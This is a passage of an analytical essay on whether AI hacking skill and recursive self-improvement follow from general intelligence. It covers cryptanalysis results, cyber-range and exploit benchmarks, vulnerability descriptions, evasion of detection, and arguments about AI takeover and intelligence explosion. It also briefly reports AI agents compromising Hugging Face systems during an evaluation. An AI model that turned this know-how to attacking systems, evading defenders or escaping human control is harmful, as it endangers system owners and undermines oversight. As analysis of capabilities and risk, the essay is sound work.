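Breaking sound encryption is extremely hard, even though the task has all four features that were supposed to make hacking easy. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's data. An attacker with an encrypted message and part of the original text can guess a key and check it almost instantly. Each guess takes little computation and alerts nobody, and cryptographers have published research on AES for more than two decades. But the version with 128-bit keys has 2^128 possible keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

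Sound encryption gives no sign of partial progress. A guess at a 128-bit key with 127 bits right produces output as scrambled as any other wrong guess, so a learner cannot tell when it is getting closer. Wei's rule allows for this exception, because he predicts only that AI will solve tasks that are both possible to solve and easy to verify. Ordinary software often reveals progress, for instance through an error message that shows which part of the program an input reached. *Mastermind* (2026) uses this by rewarding a model for intermediate milestones as it learns to reproduce bugs from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 projects.

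A better reasoner might find a mathematical shortcut, which would mean the encryption was not sound. AI has begun to find such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results from the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One is an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover the smallest HAWK key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK's designers could restore the security by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

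The other result makes the best attack on a weakened version of AES, which has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion billion messages a second, that would take more than a million years.

In the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer calls the AES result a small increment and the HAWK result much more important. The HAWK attack applied known tools more thoroughly, without fundamentally new mathematics, and the cryptographer considers this the kind of work AI excels at. The cryptographer expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, is more exposed because it needs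 mathematical problems with a convenient structure, and people have only conjectured that these problems are hard.

Anthropic published a further result on 30 November 2026, a faster method that a quantum computer could use to attack the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the method is faster only when a quantity called the degree is extremely large, whereas the standards use small fixed degrees. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers found the method would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the weakest versions of the standards. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers, though it expects researchers to improve on the quantum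 method.

So greater intelligence may weaken some encryption, and nobody can promise that any particular scheme will last. But the ability to reason about symbols does not by itself enable an AGI to break encryption, and attackers seldom need to. Anthropic's model had earlier found flaws in several widely used encryption libraries, all of them mistakes programmers made when implementing sound algorithms. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic designs, including an electronic voting scheme. Each failure was in what the designers had built on top of a hard mathematical problem, not in the problem itself.

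### Barak and Edelman on long-term plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at hacking but deny that this would let it take control of the world. They distinguish long-term goals, such as running a country, from short-term goals, such as writing software or designing a bridge, whose results people can evaluate on their own merits. They count hacking among the short-term goals, as work for engineers rather than leaders.

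Their reason is that the world is hard to predict. Better analysis improves a forecast for next week, but over long enough periods even the best forecaster does little better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI engineer might therefore far outperform a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any. They also argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and people who have powerful short-term AI of their own.

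A critic replied that even short-term goals can be hard to specify, since people using short-term AI to fight a cyberwar would have to tell it exactly what counts as hacking, or as preventing it. Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified, because people already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and anyone can test whether an exploit works. The critic conceded that hacking was an especially bad example of a goal that is hard to specify, but added that fully specifying secure behaviour would take enormous effort for most real software, and that a proof of security may not cover flaws in the hardware. Barak said his argument did not need formal proofs. He expected attackers and defenders to keep racing to find unknown flaws, with AI helping both.

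Both were partly right, because attack and defence need different kinds of evidence. An attacker needs only one input that works and can check it by running it, while a defender has to show that no such input exists, which no amount of testing can prove. A successful hack is therefore easier to verify than security, so it is easier to train a model to find flaws than to write flawless software.

Barak and Edelman's essay also gives a reason to doubt that long attacks are as easy to learn as short ones. If a model gets a reward only at the end, and each step risks a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 20% risk at each step, about one attempt in nine gets through ten steps, but only about one in 70,000 gets through fifty. They point out that AlphaZero could learn chess partly because a program can return to an earlier position and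 try another move. A model practicing hacking in containers can also return to an earlier state, and rewards for intermediate milestones reduce the number of steps before a reward. Neither gives a model much experience of spending months inside a large company's network while security staff look for intruders.

### General systems and specialised tools

Any automated search, even one with no general intelligence, works better when success can be checked and attempts take few resources. The service that supplied the bugs for *MiMo-V2.6* finds them through repeated brute-force attempts. Other programs turn the target's code into logical constraints and solve for an input that satisfies them. Cho uses such tools to illustrate hacking as symbol manipulation, but they also show that a program can do some of this work without being able to do anything else.

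Specialised training can help a language model too. Zhuo and colleagues trained models on their 658 targets, and the best one solved 31.9% of test challenges on its first attempt with 32 billion parameters, a modest number by the standards of leading models. They describe this result as rivalling much better-known general models of the time. General methods do not always win in chess, either. Barak and Edelman note that recent versions of the Stockfish engine, which contains much hand-written chess knowledge, beat programs that learned by reinforcement alone.

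The written literature on hacking favours a general system more than any other feature of the task. A tool that mutates inputs cannot read a manual, guess what a programmer misunderstood, or notice that an old theorem applies to a new design. The HAWK attack began with an extensive review of published research, and the person supervising it was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The model also ran its experiments with ordinary mathematical software, so a general system can use specialised tools instead of having to replace them. The nature of hacking gives good reason to think that machines can learn it, but weaker reason to think that they need general intelligence to do so.

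### Skill at hacking and success at it

An attacker's skill is its ability to find and use whatever weaknesses exist, but its success also depends on the target, how much access the attacker has, and what the defender does. Cho's simple login policy takes almost no skill but would succeed against a server with a common password, while a brilliant hacker would fail against a server with no reachable flaw.

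The most direct way to produce such a server is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. In Cho's terms, L_exploit is then empty for any attack that would violate the property. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI assistance could greatly expand the amount of verified software. A proof covers only the stated property and depends on its assumptions. For example, a proof that a program never reads outside its own memory does not protect the server if an employee gives away a password. The cryptography blog post similarly notes that a computer can check a proof's reasoning, but experts often have to check whether the theorem states what people meant.

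Most software will remain unverified for some time, so patching matters more for now. Schneier expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, because they can use it to find flaws before releasing a product, but he expected a dangerous transition while older systems were still in use. One of his readers was less hopeful, saying that companies barely check software before they ship it and have little incentive to do more.

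Defenders have since gained access to some of the same AI. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could secure their own products. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* describes an early result in which Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. But Anthropic reports that AI now finds so many bugs that the people who confirm and fix them struggle to keep up.

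An attacker's chance of finding a flaw can depend heavily on how many times the defender has already searched. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an AI has a 90% chance of finding each one in a single search. The defender searches once and repairs everything the AI finds. If an attacker then runs an independent search with the same AI, it has about an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the defender searches three times before release, the attacker's chance falls to about 2%, although its skill has not changed. In practice the searches would not be independent, because a model is likely to miss the same flaws each time. This overlap would also help the defender, as long as the attacker has no better model.

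The defender's advantage disappears if nobody installs the repair. Hospitals, factories and households keep old equipment running for years, and some of it no longer receives updates. Each published repair can also help attackers, who may find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

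## How hacking skill has tracked general ability in real models

Between 2025 and late 2026, the leading AI models became much better at hacking as they improved at programming, reasoning and working for long periods without help. If the hacking skill came from those general abilities, an AGI built by similar methods would probably have it too, whereas a developer could more easily leave out a skill that came from separate security training. The results so far mostly suggest that it came from the general abilities. But all of these models had learned from a great deal of code, and in some systems hacking skill has not tracked general ability.

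### Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote the same day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this ability. They attributed it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

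Hacking ability improved abruptly between Claude Opus 4.6 and a later model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.6 write exploits for flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. In another test, models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash from 1 (an ordinary crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never higher, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

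A model might do well on old flaws because its training data described them. Carlini and colleagues therefore had Mythos Preview look for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that nobody has yet reported. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

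One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers on the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. Because the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting and looking at the sign of the result. This works only if the numbers are fairly close together. A false start value about two billion away appeared to come both before the gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

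The search that found this flaw took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

These results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview can do more than repeat what it has read, but much weaker evidence that hacking skill follows from intelligence. One of the three abilities to which Anthropic attributes the improvement is "code", which is also what hackers work on. A model with no special training in writing exploits can still have been trained on millions of programs and published bug reports. Carlini and colleagues evidently expected Mythos Preview to have seen such reports, since they switched to zero-days partly to rule out the possibility that it was remembering known bugs. The emulated poet discussed earlier would not have had this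 training.

A better test would compare two models with equal reasoning ability, one of them trained without code or security texts. If that model learned to hack as quickly as the other once it had manuals and practice machines, general reasoning would explain most of the skill. Without that comparison, Anthropic's statement supports the claim that current methods of building general AI also produce models that can hack, but not the claim that any possible AGI could. The statement also may not apply to other companies' models, since MiMo-V2.6's developers deliberately trained it to reproduce software bugs.

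### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured the hacking ability of models from several companies since 2023. It uses short tasks that test one skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack with many steps.

The short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a set of 95 in four levels of difficulty. The advanced ones include figuring out how a compiled program works, writing exploits for memory flaws, attacking weak cryptography and unpacking disguised malicious software. At the expert level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4% success rate and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview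 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert tasks.

The cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company with about 20 computers in four separate parts of its network. The model starts on the network without a password and has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move between computers and reach a protected database. AISI divides this into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts.

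A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither model could complete it at first, although both got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these new results and also raises GPT-5.5's count on The Last Ones to 3 of 10.

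Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. They had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year, counting from late 2024, when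 companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that took experts eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours. In these tests, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

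The exact doubling time is uncertain for other reasons too. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The trend is also based on few models, though leaving out any one of them only changes the estimate from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. It is much more certain that models are improving rapidly than that they are improving at any particular rate.

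AISI compares its figure with results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024, very close to AISI's estimate for hacking. According to The Decoder, AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. AISI's tests fit this view but cannot confirm it, because they measure finished models, not the effects of different kinds of training. If this view is right, models will get better at hacking as their general abilities improve, even at companies that do not aim for it.

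### Epoch AI's index

The research group Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score for each model in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A single score helps because different companies report different tests, and because strong models get nearly everything right on the older ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind the index:

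predicted score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

- m is a model and b is a benchmark.
- C_m is the model's capability, the number that the index reports.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50% on that benchmark. For each model, Epoch picks the capability value whose predicted scores best fit the model's real scores. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

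On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached the same level around November 2026 rather than April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Epoch thinks some people underrated Mythos Preview because they had seen results from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, and others because they had relied on benchmarks where both models were near the maximum score.

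Epoch scales its cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so comparing the two cannot show whether hacking or general ability has grown faster. The comparison can still show that a particular model is stronger in security than its general score would predict. Being seven months ahead of the cyber trend is not enough to show this, because a model could be just as far ahead in everything else.

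The improvement was clearest in writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one. All the models could trigger the flaws, but turning a flaw into control of the browser tab was much harder. Mythos Preview got full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the leaderboard got full control, with two flaws, and it used special software built around it.

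ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. With two hours per task and some standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview also broke into 69 more targets through a different flaw. The benchmark's creators told Epoch that only 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Epoch's count of newly published serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The model could have found flaws that earlier models would have missed, or people could have been searching much harder. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same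 flaws.

Epoch points to two findings in favour of the second explanation. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small models with freely downloadable parameters can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples. Recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it, depending on how much code the model must search and whether it has been told that something is wrong. But small models are cheap to run, so a defender could have many of them check different pieces of code at once.

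The other finding comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that turned out not to be real. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch concludes that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. However, curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, so there may have been little left to find. Mythos Preview did far better in Firefox, and Mozilla considered it as good as elite human researchers, though it found no entirely new type of flaw.

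Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Skill at writing exploits helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues report that human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases.

### Later models, up to December 2026

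Anthropic's next model of this kind, Claude Mythos 5, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that it scored 78% on ExploitBench, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought a larger change, becoming the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model qualifies if it can either write working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

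The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the same two models on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The targets had no planted flaws, so GPT-6 Astra sometimes had to discover a new one. It found, for example, a flaw in a popular database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, and Irregular says that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. This is in some tension with OpenAI's rating. In OpenAI's own expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The results may differ because the two companies used different targets and gave the model different amounts of guidance.

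AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, after Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had left open whether such models could cope with well-defended systems, and Zero Energy partly answers that question. Earlier ranges contained a weak path that their designers had planted for a model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route, and its design went through a security review. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the project took five months.

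On 1 December AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
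| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. We would expect this if general problem-solving contributes to hacking, because a memorised list of attacks would not be enough to produce such behaviour.

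The test had some weaknesses. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026. For example, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

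### Programs that hack without general ability

Specialised programs could hack long before language models were any good at it. In August 2016 seven automated systems met in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies without human help. The winner, Mayhem, combined automated testing with unusual inputs and tools that calculate which input will reach a chosen part of a program. It couldn't summarise a newspaper article, and it was nowhere near an AGI by any definition discussed earlier.

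Mayhem's skill was also narrow within hacking. DARPA had built a simplified operating system for the contest. Mayhem finished last when it competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference that week, and it had no way to trick an employee.

A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, shows what a specialised tool can miss. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and numbers them from zero. It uses 65,535 to mark a position that no slice occupies. In a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice has the same number as an empty position, so FFmpeg treats the empty position as part of that slice and writes data outside the memory it should use. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so a tool that makes random changes to ordinary videos is very unlikely to produce a frame with that many. Anthropic says that automated tools had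 run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. A reader who understands what 65,535 means in the code can work out when it will cause an error. Even so, Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working exploit.

Companies now combine general ability with specialised training. On 5 November, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes it as a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

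That comparison cannot show how much the specialised training added, because GPT-6 Cyber also started from a better general model. On ExploitGym, OpenAI compared it with an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and the score rose from 32.1% to 48.5%. Both models had security training, so at least part of the gain may have come from the better starting model, unless OpenAI also improved the security training. As more companies train directly for hacking, new results will be weaker evidence of whether the skill appears without such training. Mythos Preview is therefore better evidence of this than the stronger models that followed it.

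### General models that do badly at hacking

If hacking skill depended only on general ability, models that were similarly capable in other areas would be similarly good at hacking. Comparing old models with new ones is a poor test of this, because nearly everything about AI improved during the same period. Two abilities that each double every four or five months will rank models in almost the same order even if neither affects the other. The similarity between AISI's and METR's doubling times is still suggestive, because programming and hacking require many of the same skills.

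CyScenarioBench, which Irregular developed, requires a model to carry out a complete multi-stage attack, and scores are available for models from four companies. Epoch collected most of the scores below and confirmed with Irregular that the different companies' results were comparable. Irregular later published the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Company | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
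| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Gemini 3 Pro was one of the strongest general models when Google released it in November 2025, but it did not complete a single attack. So a model can be very good at a broad range of tasks and still fail at long attacks. Gemini 3 Pro may still have had some hacking skill, because the benchmark gives no credit for an unfinished attack. The risk of failure compounds across stages, so raising a model's reliability per stage from 80% to 97% would raise its success rate on a 20-stage attack from about 1% to about 54%. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability. The same effect may explain part of the difference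 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

Safeguards can also make a capable model look weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain cybersecurity tasks, so it could score low on a hacking test even though the underlying model has the skill.

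Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a better example of uneven ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than DeepSeek's model and was not among the best at hacking even when new. GLM-5.2 showed a smaller gap, matching Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.

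DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore had many of the individual skills but was less successful at combining them in a long attack. The missing ability may not have been specific to security, because AISI says its results cannot distinguish a model that lacks the hacking skill for a particular step from one that cannot keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, then general ability limited how well the model could use its hacking knowledge, which supports the connection between general ability and hacking skill. However, AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

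Skills within hacking can also improve at different rates. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a set of 22 smaller challenges. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, and success at attacking simulated networks rose from 94% to 100%. Success at evasion, which means avoiding detection, only rose from 51% to 52%, even though GPT-6 Astra was a much better hacker overall. A model may get less useful practice at evasion because an attacker often can't tell whether a defender has noticed something.

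Evading detection matters a great deal when attacking a company with security staff, but AISI's ranges have not required it. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but often set off alarms would do well on The Last Ones and might fail quickly against a bank. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and a real-time response to attacks.

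## What self-improvement means, and whether general intelligence is enough to begin it

We can test whether a model hacks well by giving it a system to break into. Self-improvement is harder to test because people use the term for at least four different processes, and an AI might be capable of only some of them.

### Four processes with one name

In self-editing, a program changes its own code, which does not necessarily make it more capable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give the example of polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without performing any better. AI agents can edit themselves more usefully. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tools, stores its notes and organises its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own harness and keeps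 an archive of alternative versions that later rewrites can start from.

In successor design, an AI creates a different and better AI. The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tried the simplest version of this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could with the computing power available to it. From that one prompt, the AI trained a small model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tested several. The AI had carried out the steps of making a model, but the new model was far less capable than the AI itself.

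In assisted research, people lead the work and AI speeds it up, while in a closed loop AI does all of it. The boundary between them is unclear. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement, and its members had to ask whether the term still applied if people supplied the hardware or approved each proposal. He warns that approval can become a formality. A judge may rarely overrule a program that labels a defendant "high-risk", and overruling a superhuman AI would be even harder.

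The number of people involved does not determine whether a process is recursive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, write one round of improvement as:

X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k))

- k is the number of the round.
- X is whatever the process is improving.
- Φ is the feedback, such as test results.
- I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep.

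The process is recursive if it improves I as well as X and uses the new version of I in later rounds. If every round uses the same I, the process is only repeated optimisation, however much X improves.

| Process | Example | When it is recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Self-editing | An agent rewrites its harness | The rewrite makes it better at later rewrites |
| Successor design | A model trains a new model | The new model is a better designer than its maker |
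| Assisted research | Engineers use a model to write training code | The model they produce helps them more than the last one did |
| Closed loop | AI agents do all the research | The agents also get better at doing research |

Assisted research can therefore be recursive, while a closed loop that tunes a chess program by the same method every night is not. Researchers can test whether an improver has improved by starting the old and new versions from the same system with the same resources. Liu and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In MetaRSI-v1, the updated improver raised scores by 7.2 points in the next period and the original by 4.9, though the gains shrank over time with both. In AIDE², the two ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better. Recursion on a small scale may therefore already exist. Whether an AGI could begin a process that takes AI far beyond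 human ability is a separate question.

### Good's argument

The classic argument that it could happen comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. (True by definition.)
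2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Conceptual.)
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a far better designer of machines than any person. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people could design a better machine than that one. (Empirical.)
5. The same is true of each later machine, and each one does design its successor. (Empirical.)
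6. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, but a large group might have built it. Suppose a thousand engineers spend ten years building a machine that is a far better engineer than any one of them. It may still be a worse engineer than all of them together, and could take longer than ten years to build something better than itself. There might also be no better machine to build with the materials available. Premise 4 needs evidence on both points, which the definition of ultraintelligence can't provide.

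The argument also starts from a machine well above the level of an AGI, which by most definitions only matches people. Good expected people to design the first ultraintelligent machine and machines to design the later ones. He thought people would have to understand more about the brain or human thought to design the first one. So even if every premise is true, the argument does not show that an AGI could begin the process.

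Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that does not count against the argument, which is about what would happen after someone built one.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap below Good's starting point. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

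1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise assumes that there are no defeaters, by which Chalmers means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to proceed would be a defeater.

Chalmers supports the second premise with the concept of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. If AI comes from an extendible method, people will be able to use the method to make AI+. Whether it will is an empirical question. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a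 more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading models come from machine learning and have kept getting stronger, so his premise looks well supported for AI of this kind.

However, human researchers do the extending. An AGI that couldn't improve anything would still satisfy the second premise, as long as its makers could repeat their work and do it better. Self-improvement enters only with the third premise, which starts from a system already more intelligent than any human.

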